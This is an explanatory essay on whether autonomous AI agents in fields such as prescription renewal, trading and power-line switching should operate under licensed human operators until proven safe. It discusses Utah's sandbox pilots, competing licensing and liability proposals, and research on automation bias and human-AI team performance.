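# Licensed human operators as a transitional requirement for autonomous AI agents

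## What a licensed-operator rule for AI agents would require

A licensed-operator rule is a proposed regulation for AI agents in fields such as finance, medicine and infrastructure. These agents give advice and also act by themselves, for example by placing orders or issuing prescriptions. The rule would let a company run an agent only under a licensed operator, a named person who holds a required credential and is answerable for what the agent does. It would apply until there is evidence that the agent is safe without that person.

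Prescription renewal by an AI agent is a useful example because Utah has tried it. The state's regulatory sandbox waives named rules for one company for a limited time and under monitoring. In October 2025 Utah signed a sandbox agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI agent renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The agent looks up the latest version of the prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. If the guidelines support a renewal, the agent can send the order straight to the pharmacy. However, the original terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required a Utah-licensed physician to review each renewal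 for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received it.

When a physician must review every renewal, the patient waits for the review and the company pays for it, even on the many renewals that nobody would question. In exchange, the physician can stop a mistaken order before the pharmacy fills it and may notice something the guidelines do not cover. The American College of Physicians objected to Utah's plan to drop the review later, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. How much a physician can spot depends on what the agent has collected, and reviewers in the pilot asked for more information on some renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

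The proposal combines a human role (approving, watching or checking what the agent does) with a credential (the qualification the law requires for that role). A regulator could require either one alone. A clerk who approves each prescription renewal, for example, fills the role without the credential. Utah permits the reverse in the later stages of its pilots, where a renewal can carry the name of a physician who never saw it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician stands behind every refill, either by signing it or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI.

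It is unclear how accountable that physician is. In the Doctronic agreement, Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The office says the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the signed clause. A licence loses much of its purpose if the licensing authority will not act against its holder.

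The operator role and the credential also need separate justifications. The role is worth requiring if a human catches mistakes that the agent makes. Requiring a credential as well is worthwhile if people who hold it catch more of those mistakes than other staff would, or take more care because they could lose their licence.

In medicine, most of the rule is already law. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Regulators in medicine must decide when to lift an existing requirement, whereas a regulator would first have to create a requirement for work that anyone may do without a licence, such as ordinary purchasing.

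### Licensing, certification and registration

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, distinguishes the usual credentials by whether the law lets only holders do the work and whether it lets only holders use the job title. The last column below applies its definitions to AI agents.

| Credential | Who may do the work | Who may use the title | Proof of competence | Effect on the oversight of an AI agent |
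|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Holders only | Holders only | Education and experience that the state prescribes | Nobody else could lawfully oversee the agent |
| Certification | Anyone | Holders only | Criteria that the state or an industry body sets | A company could still use uncertified staff |
| Registration | People on the state's list | Anyone | None | The state would know who oversees the agent, but not whether they are any good at it |

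Job titles don't reliably show whether an occupation requires a licence. Registered nurses are in fact licensed, as the Minnesota House of Representatives notes in its guidance on health occupations, and the National Governors Association makes the same point about certified nurse aides in federally regulated nursing facilities. A credential is a licence if people cannot lawfully do the work without it. A licensed-operator rule needs this kind of credential because a company could lawfully ignore a certification scheme.

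Licensing is also the most restrictive option, and states have tests for when it fits. Under Nebraska's test, which the National Governors Association quotes, the work must have enough potential for harm to justify restricting entry, practitioners must work independently and be impossible to supervise closely, their scope of practice must be easy to distinguish from other professions, and the tasks must not be ones the public mostly does for itself. A physician who approves prescription renewals easily meets these criteria. "AI agent operator" as a separate occupation would have trouble meeting the scope criterion, because overseeing an agent that renews prescriptions has little in common with overseeing one that trades bonds. This is a reason to add the oversight duty to existing licences where a suitable profession exists.

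### Who could hold the licence

A regulator could license the person who oversees an AI agent, the developer that built it, the company that runs it, or the agent itself.

The proposal would license the human operator. A licensing body can test a person's knowledge, hold them to a standard and bar them from the work. The weakness is that when an agent acts too fast or too opaquely for the operator to change the outcome, the operator can only take the blame.

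The think tank Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes that liability should move from users to developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control over them. The proposal is modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for the way it drives while it is driving itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is. Licensing differs from liability because it determines who may act, rather than who answers for harm afterwards. But the same reasoning about control applies, because testing an overseer's competence protects nobody if the overseer cannot use that competence.

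The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a milder instrument, "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to developers. Other developers could use the certificates to learn how an agent behaves. In the governors' terms, this is closer to certification than to a licence, unless a law banned running an agent without a certificate.

Licensing the company that operates an agent would cover decisions an individual employee cannot make, such as how many people oversee the agent, how long they have for each case and whether anyone keeps records. Utah's agreements are close to this kind of licence. Each one covers a named company, a described product and a defined set of tasks, and the company must insure itself against harm from the AI. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy insists that it does not license AI companies to practise a profession. The operating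 company can also be the developer, as with Doctronic, which built its agent and runs it. Some proposals favour licensing the AI itself, but although a regulator could withdraw approval from a piece of software, it could not hold the software answerable as it can a physician.

These alternatives matter even to someone who prefers a licensed person now, because a regulator that stops requiring a licensed operator may require the company or the developer to hold a licence instead.

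### Three forms of human involvement

"Human oversight" covers arrangements with very different effects. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a human must approve each action before it takes effect. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while a human watches and can intervene. Under retrospective review, a human checks all or a sample of the actions after they have taken effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the choice among such arrangements as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A regulator can therefore require prior approval even for a very capable agent, without first showing that it performs poorly.

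Suppose that an agent issues 1,000 renewals a day and gets 10 wrong, and that a physician needs three minutes to read a case and recognises seven in ten of the wrong ones. For supervision, suppose also that the software flags 50 cases, including 6 of the wrong ones, and that a physician on an eight-hour shift opens only those 50.

| Arrangement | Does the patient wait? | Physician hours per day | Wrong renewals found | When the physician finds them |
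|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Yes | 50 | 7 | Before the order goes out |
| Supervision | No | 8 | About 4 | Perhaps in time to cancel the order |
| Retrospective review of every case | No | 50 | 7 | After the order has gone out |
| Retrospective review of a 10% sample | No | 5 | Fewer than 1 | After the order has gone out |

Reviewing every case afterward takes as much work as approving each one beforehand and finds the same errors. Patients get their medicine sooner, but some take the wrong one until somebody calls them. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs included atorvastatin, for cholesterol, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A few days' delay in correcting a mistake would usually matter much less with atorvastatin than with apixaban.

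The sample does little to protect individual patients. Each wrong renewal has a 10% chance of being sampled, and the physician then has a 70% chance of recognizing the error, so the overall chance of catching it is 7%. The chance of catching at least one of the day's ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The sample is mainly useful for measuring the agent's error rate. After 20 days the physician has read 2,000 cases and should have found about 14 errors, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles.

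The estimated benefit of prior approval depends heavily on the assumption that the physician recognises seven wrong renewals in ten. After weeks of reading correct renewals, the physician could recognise fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it when one should. At three in ten, prior approval would still take 50 hours a day and would stop three errors.

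Public descriptions often don't distinguish between these forms. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, October 2026) reported that Utah's newest pilots could eventually deliver medication without human review. Nolla Health, one of the companies, described its pilot as running under physician oversight, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Both descriptions can fit the pilot's final stage, in which the agent prescribes alone and a physician checks a sample each week.

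### What makes the requirement transitional

A transitional requirement has an exit criterion, a result fixed in advance that ends or loosens it. Utah's office describes something similar for its pilots, where an AI tool ordinarily has to reach a set agreement rate (the share of cases in which a human reviewer accepts the AI's decision) before it moves to lighter monitoring. An expiry date would be simpler to administer, but it would lift the requirement even if nothing had been learned.

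Evidence that an agent can work safely alone has to come at least partly from the period when the requirement applies, and prior approval makes that evidence harder to collect. If a physician corrects the agent's mistakes before they reach anyone, patients' health depends on the work of both and is little guide to how the agent would do alone. The operating company therefore has to record what the agent decided before the physician intervened, and how often and why the physician disagreed. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires monthly reports with agreement rates for both approved and refused prescription renewals. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe for independent use. Automation bias is one reason to take the objection seriously, because a reviewer who has stopped looking closely also agrees more often.

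The rule must also provide a way to restore the operator requirement. A reversion trigger does this when a specified event occurs or a measured rate passes a limit fixed in advance, such as a stated number of serious errors per thousand sampled renewals. Utah instead leaves reversal to officials. Its office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and an agreement also ends after its 12-month term unless officials extend it. In either case, the ordinary rules apply again. The expiry is a protective default, but during the term the ordinary rules return only if officials choose to act. Restoring prior approval also requires physicians, so a company that has let its physicians go would have to stop its agent until it had hired replacements.

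### Why the question is pressing now

By autumn 2026, AI agents in Utah had gone from repeating a physician's choice of treatment to choosing the initial treatment themselves. Nolla Health's pilot, which began in September, lets an agent issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments from preapproved options. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients but reviews those for the next 500 only after they are issued. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the publication that a state sandbox cannot waive federal requirements, which leaves open whether the agent needed federal review as a medical device. Utah's sandbox accepts applications from any regulated field, and its office attributes the concentration in health care to heavy state regulation of medicine and to tools that have advanced faster than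 the rules. In April 2025, Interface listed grocery orders and warehouse logistics among the tasks agents perform. Much of that work involves no licensed professional whose approval a state could keep or waive.

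## Deciding which activities need a licensed operator

People order groceries without a licence, and a regulator would gain little by requiring one when an AI agent places the order. A mistake costs a few dollars, which the shop will usually refund. The case for a licensed operator gets stronger as mistakes get more serious. But seriousness alone doesn't justify requiring an operator, because some serious mistakes happen too fast for a human to stop, and others look so much like correct actions that a human would let them through.

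### The case for the rule

The most practical argument for requiring a licensed operator is that existing law depends on having a person to hold responsible. The medical reference service epocrates noted in August 2026 that regulation and liability in medicine assume a supervising human, and that no payment category exists for care without a clinician. When an agent working alone prescribes the wrong dose, the patient may not know whether to sue the developer or the clinic. With a licensed operator, the patient can complain about a named person, and the licensing board can discipline that person.

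The operator may also stop the error. Older clinical software advises a clinician, who at least in theory checks the advice before acting on it. Agents that act alone remove this check. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* raised this danger after Utah announced its renewal pilot.

Supervised use produces evidence about real patients, who forget which medicines they take and describe symptoms badly. Such evidence can also come from shadow deployment, in which the AI reaches decisions on live cases but clinicians treat the patients as they otherwise would. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that shadow deployment is among the testing methods in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in August 2026. Shadow deployment shows what an agent would have done but not how patients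 respond once it acts, so a supervised period is still useful afterward.

Legislatures and insurers need time too. The law firm Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* found growing state and federal interest in AI liability in mid-2026 but no proposal that had passed. In the meantime, an operator keeps the existing arrangements for liability and payment working. Once a legislature has decided who pays and who is liable, this argument no longer supports keeping the operator.

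### Objections and replies

Businesses object to the cost and delay of operator review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA to make clinician oversight central to the framework's design, so its letter is better read as an objection to broad rules than to oversight. A regulator can answer that objection by requiring an operator only for actions where the harm prevented outweighs the expense and delay of review.

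The objection that required review limits access to care is harder to answer. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, health economist Alon Bergman described a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. AI that helps the remaining clinicians work faster is useful, he argued, but the number of clinicians still limits how many patients they can treat. Only AI that works with little or no supervision adds capacity. One reply is that the reviewer can be in another city and needs less time than an appointment takes. If a three-minute review replaces a 15-minute visit, one physician can cover five times as many patients. But the number of physicians would still limit how many patients are treated, and where the realistic alternative to the agent is no care at all, a review requirement could easily do more harm than the errors it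 prevents.

Licensing rules can also protect the income of people who already hold the licence. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and his members would be paid for that work. They could still be right. The sensible response is to make the regulator publish its evidence of a safety benefit and to give people outside the profession a vote on the rule.

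The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a think tank that wants faster adoption of medical AI, goes much further. Any general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI services may do would need written findings and a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member board. The board has four clinicians, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as technology or patient safety. If all the clinicians and the public member wanted to require physician review, they would still be one vote short. This protects against self-interested physicians by letting the other four members together block a restriction.

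The last objection is that the oversight may exist in name only. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that automation bias and rushed workloads limit what clinicians can catch. Medical Economics reports that the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his coauthors go further in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and that humans who try to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse.

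If that is right, the requirement becomes harmful at some point, which is a reason to end it then but not necessarily to skip it. The claim applies only after somebody has shown that the AI is consistently better at what matters. In UCSF's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replied that doing clinical tasks better is not the same as producing better care. He cited a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI decision support improved the documentation of diagnoses but did not reduce treatment failure. A regulator should want experimental evidence on whether a human helps with a particular task before making the role permanent.

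### A test for regulators

The FDA paper offers a starting point. It sorts AI functions by how independently they act, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each combination would get. The paper also proposes no separate framework for agents. The agency was only asking for comments and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

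There is a further gap for present purposes. The FDA's scale treats an action under supervision as less risky than the same action without it. That is true only if the supervisor can do something useful. A test for requiring an operator has to ask about this directly:

1. How much harm could a wrong action do, including the same mistake repeated across many cases?
2. Can somebody undo the action, and how much damage occurs before they do?
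3. Does a human have time to act before the harm occurs?
4. Could a human recognise the error from the information available?
5. Would a cheaper safeguard do the same work?

If the harm is small or easy to undo, the regulator can let the agent act without an operator. If the harm is serious but a human could not recognise the error or would not have time to stop it, an operator would add cost and give people someone to blame, but would not make the activity safer. The regulator then needs another safeguard, and if there isn't one, it should keep the agent out of that activity. An operator is worth requiring when the harm is serious, a human could catch the error in time, and no cheaper safeguard would catch it.

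The credential also matters for recognising the error. The FDA paper suggests heavier controls on tools that patients use directly because people without medical training are worse at spotting mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

For prior approval, the comparison of costs and benefits is simple to write down. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, q the chance that the operator recognises and stops a wrong one, H the average harm that stopping it prevents, c the cost of a review and d the cost of the delay. Approval is worth requiring when

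p × q × H > c + d

In the earlier renewal example, the agent gets 1% of renewals wrong and the physician catches seven in ten of the errors. At an assumed $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50. If we ignore delay, the average wrong renewal must do more than about $1,070 of harm to justify the reviews. If software that checks doses and drug interactions removes six in ten of the errors before the review, the physician still has to read nearly every case but finds fewer errors, so the threshold rises to about $2,680. If automation bias also cuts the share of errors the physician catches to three in ten, the threshold rises to $6,250.

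These numbers leave out correct renewals that the physician wrongly blocks, and the errors that remain after the software check may well be harder to spot. Both would raise the threshold. When deciding whether an activity needs an operator, a regulator should count only the errors that the operator would catch after cheap safeguards are in place.

### Trades, prescriptions and power lines

The table shows how the test applies to three hypothetical agents. The first trades shares within milliseconds, the second renews prescriptions, and the third opens and closes switches on power lines so that crews can make planned repairs.

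| Question | Trading shares | Renewing prescriptions | Switching power lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm? | Could bankrupt the firm and disrupt the market | Trivial to fatal, depending on the drug | Could kill a repair worker or cause a blackout |
| Can somebody undo it? | Rarely | Often, if they find it soon enough | They can restore power, but not a life |
| Does a human have time? | No | Yes | Yes |
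| Could a human recognise the error? | Not order by order | Often, with enough of the patient's history | Usually, if they know where the crews are |
| Is there a cheaper safeguard? | Yes, automatic limits on orders and losses | In part | In part |
| Result | Automatic limits, and a human who can halt trading | Physician approval for riskier drugs, sampling for the rest | A licensed operator approves each switching plan |

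A high-speed trading agent could do enormous damage, but requiring a human to approve its orders makes no sense because nobody could check them fast enough. Software can enforce a limit on order size at the agent's speed. People are useful before trading starts, when they set the limits, and after it stops, when they decide whether to resume. Human approval could work for an agent that reallocates a pension fund once a month, because somebody could spend a day checking its plan.

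For prescriptions, the regulator can try several cheaper safeguards before requiring a licensed operator. It can restrict the list of drugs and require automatic interaction checks, and a pharmacist already sees the order. A pharmacist may catch a dangerous combination but often won't know that the patient's condition has changed. That risk probably justifies requiring a physician's approval for a blood thinner such as apixaban, where a wrong dose can cause a bleed or a stroke, but probably not for a cholesterol drug such as atorvastatin.

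The case for an operator is strongest for planned switching. The worst error is to energise a line while a crew is working on it. Physical locks and grounding protect the crew from many such errors, but they do not prevent a plan that would leave a hospital dependent on a single line. A trained operator has time to notice this problem, and to telephone the crew when the records look wrong. The requirement should not cover disconnecting a line during a short circuit, because equipment has to do this in a fraction of a second and waiting for approval would be dangerous. A regulator should therefore apply the test to each kind of action, since the same agent may need an operator for some actions and not for others.

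### Licensing the AI itself

Two groups of health policy researchers want to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) wrote *Software as a Medical Practitioner* in response to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off, which they thought might still be a stretch. Under their plan, an AI system would pass the equivalent of national board examinations and then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", in an accredited health system. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, the patients it may serve and how much autonomy it has. It would take updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board could put it on probation, require changes or revoke its licence.

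Only some functions would keep a human operator. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the licence would come with guidance on clinician oversight for each function. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, or where the licence is restricted. Liability would move to the developer as autonomy increases, much as Interface proposes for agents in general.

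Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel set out a similar plan in JAMA in April 2026. According to Hodges (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, it concerns agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that an agent would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its cases during a supervised period in the clinic where it will work. The licence would last one or two years and cover a defined scope. It might allow the agent to take histories and recommend next steps but still require a clinician for prescriptions. A new federal office would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states.

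The supervised period matters more than the exam because a medical exam supplies the facts of a case, whereas an agent in a clinic has to get them from the patient. Bergman himself warned that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a particular hospital. Both plans therefore need licensed clinicians at the start, so they are better understood as ways to end an operator requirement than as reasons never to have one.

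### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute's bill would instead license the company that provides the clinical service. Class A covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers those that do, and Class C covers coaching, monitoring and therapy that involve no diagnosis. Each licence carries an autonomy level. L0 is a voluntary licence for exempt tools, L1 is for advice about critical or urgent conditions, L2 is for agents that act under a licensed provider who can intervene, and L3 is for agents that act with no human supervising each case.

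A prescription renewal agent would need L2 or L3. Even at L2, the provider supervises the agent and need not approve each renewal. During a provisional period, normally at least two years, a state official could choose to require physicians to review a set number of cases. A company can move from L2 to L3 by showing that its agent meets or exceeds human benchmarks.

The bill is also weaker on accountability than its list of safeguards suggests. Companies at L2 and L3 must appoint a physician as medical director, but the appointment alone does not make that physician liable for what the agent does. Other licensing boards could not impose supervision requirements that restrict a licensed service. If the official misses the decision deadline, usually 90 days, the company can get a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. It could then start work before anyone has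 decided whether a physician should review its first cases.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills to state legislators, has posted a member's draft of a closely matching text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. An Iowa bill to create the same kind of company licence entered committee in March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026). Some legislators prefer prohibition. The law firm Dechert reported that a pending New Hampshire bill would ban using AI to provide any service that requires a professional licence, which would leave no agent for an operator to oversee.

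### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, proposes certificates for AI agents generally, not just those used in medicine. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user directs the work, collaborates with the agent, advises it, approves its important actions, or can only watch and switch it off. A certificate would cap the level at which an agent may run, given its model, its tools and the setting it works in. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and an outside body would test this. A new tool or setting would require renewal.

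A certificate at the "approver" level would help a regulator enforce prior approval, because somebody would have checked that the agent stops and asks. But it would not guarantee that a licensed operator, or any human, does the approving, because in this framework the user needs no credential and can be another AI agent. A regulator would have to require separately that the user be a licensed human. Feng and colleagues also leave open how to keep users from approving requests without reviewing them.

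### Liability and compulsory insurance

A regulator could instead drop the operator requirement, make the company liable for harm and require it to carry insurance. The company would then hire human reviewers wherever they cost less than the claims they prevent, and its insurer could require reviewers or charge more without them. This approach draws on what the company knows about its own agents, and it works in fields that have no licensed profession.

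It works less well when losses could exceed the insurance cover. The Cicero Institute's bill suggests malpractice insurance of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, plus a bond of at least $50,000. The agent in the renewal example gets ten renewals wrong a day, or 3,650 a year. If one in a thousand of those led to a $1 million claim, claims would average $3.65 million a year, and a single software fault could produce many at once. Officials could demand more cover, since the bill requires them to consider the number of patients. But the bill also limits damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the least is known about the agent, and this reduces the company's incentive to pay for human review.

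The proposals differ most in what the human does after any trial period ends.

| Proposal | Who holds the credential | Human role during a trial | Human role afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The AI system | Clinicians supervise the pilot | Clinicians supervise higher-risk functions |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | The AI system | Clinicians review cases | Clinicians handle cases outside the AI's scope |
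| Cicero Institute, L2 | The company | Physician review if the state requires it | A licensed provider can intervene |
| Cicero Institute, L3 | The company | Physician review if the state requires it | A medical director oversees the service, not each case |
| Autonomy certificates | The developer, for a specific agent | No trial on real cases | Depends on the level, and the user need not be human |
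| Compulsory insurance | Nobody | None required | Whatever the company or its insurer chooses |

Insurance is a reasonable substitute for a licensed operator when money can repair the harm, as with a mistaken purchase. It is a poor substitute in power-line switching, because a mistake can kill a worker and a payment to the family cannot repair that harm.

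## Testing whether a human operator makes an AI agent safer

Whether an operator requirement is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the agent's errors the operator catches, and a licence doesn't show this. An operator can also do damage by blocking correct actions. A regulator can measure both rates, and earlier experiments suggest the likely results.

### How operators fail

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The jumps came every few minutes, whereas a physician who reads 160 renewals in a shift, 1% of them wrong, would have only one or two errors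 to catch all day. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, blames the same weakness for the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The autothrottle malfunctioned, and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

Automation bias affects even operators who are paying attention. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, which supports requiring a credential, but very experienced radiologists still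 got more than half of these cases wrong. A regulator would not allow an agent that was wrong nearly this often, and radiologists who saw fewer errors might well have trusted the product more.

Human operators are particularly likely to miss errors that are hard to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and the AI's explanations don't reliably help. This is a concern for prescription renewals, where the physician may know only what the agent asked the patient.

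A trial with real patients was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the appointment with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison does not show whether they would have noticed an incorrect assessment.

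An operator may also lose the skill that justified requiring a licence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed at the centres, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. If AI caused the drop, a physician who approves an agent's renewals for years but no longer treats patients could also become a worse reviewer.

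Some operators notice the problem but cannot take over in time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. A supervision rule has to allow enough time for slow drivers rather than rely on the average.

The remaining failure is overriding an AI that is right. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did no better on average when they were given its results, because they gave those results too little weight. A good operator therefore has to be able to tell correct actions from wrong ones. If a regulator only told operators to be more sceptical, they would accept fewer wrong actions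 but would probably block more correct ones too.

### What happens when people and AI work together

The best starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread.

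People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One research team in the sample used the same experimental design on two tasks and found that people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one and better than either alone on the other. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. On bird photographs, the AI also scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a licensed professional is a useful check on a mediocre agent but becomes less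 useful as the agent improves.

Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI from 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular task.

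Clinical studies have found similar results, with exceptions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, which found that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In the randomised simulation *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with a live AI assistant did not perform significantly differently from the AI alone. Their odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's, so the study was too small to show that the physicians added nothing.

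The clearest exception is a writing task. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, researchers at one hospital compared explanations of end-of-life care for intensive care patients. Health professionals rated medical validity highly in an estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by physicians, 65% of the texts physicians wrote alone and 53% of the unrevised AI drafts. Physicians who revise a draft can keep what is good in it, so they have more ways to improve on the agent's work than physicians who approve or refuse a prescription.

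How the person and the AI share the work also matters. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of an AI system designed for collaboration, clinicians who used it for a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who used it for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, although they call this analysis exploratory. Rajpurkar has proposed such a split for radiology, with the AI reading cases where its confidence is high and clinicians reading the rest. An operator might likewise do more good by taking over cases where the agent's confidence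 is low than by approving every case.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The findings are therefore reasonably good evidence about prior approval, but much weaker evidence about retrospective review or about supervision, where the agent acts unless somebody stops it.

### The comparison that two prominent studies leave out

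In October 2026 Microsoft AI published results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Its researchers had turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that a language model held the case file and revealed a finding only when the AI or physician asked for it. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

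These differences are large, and the typical cases matter more for regulation than the very hard ones, which a hospital would normally give to specialists. The AI was much better at diagnosis in this simulation, but the physicians worked alone and never saw its answers. The study therefore cannot show whether a physician overseeing the AI would have caught some of its remaining errors or overruled correct answers. Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital may not answer this question either, because it will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones.

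The Swedish mammography trial has the opposite gap. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and the rate of correct all-clears was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). The researchers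 had set out to show only that AI did not make this rate worse.

| Study | AI alone | Professionals using AI | Professionals without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, very hard cases (correct diagnoses) | 83% | Not tested | 36% |
| Microsoft, typical emergency cases (correct diagnoses) | 80% | Not tested | 47% |
| Swedish trial (cancers found) | Not tested | 80.5% | 73.8% |

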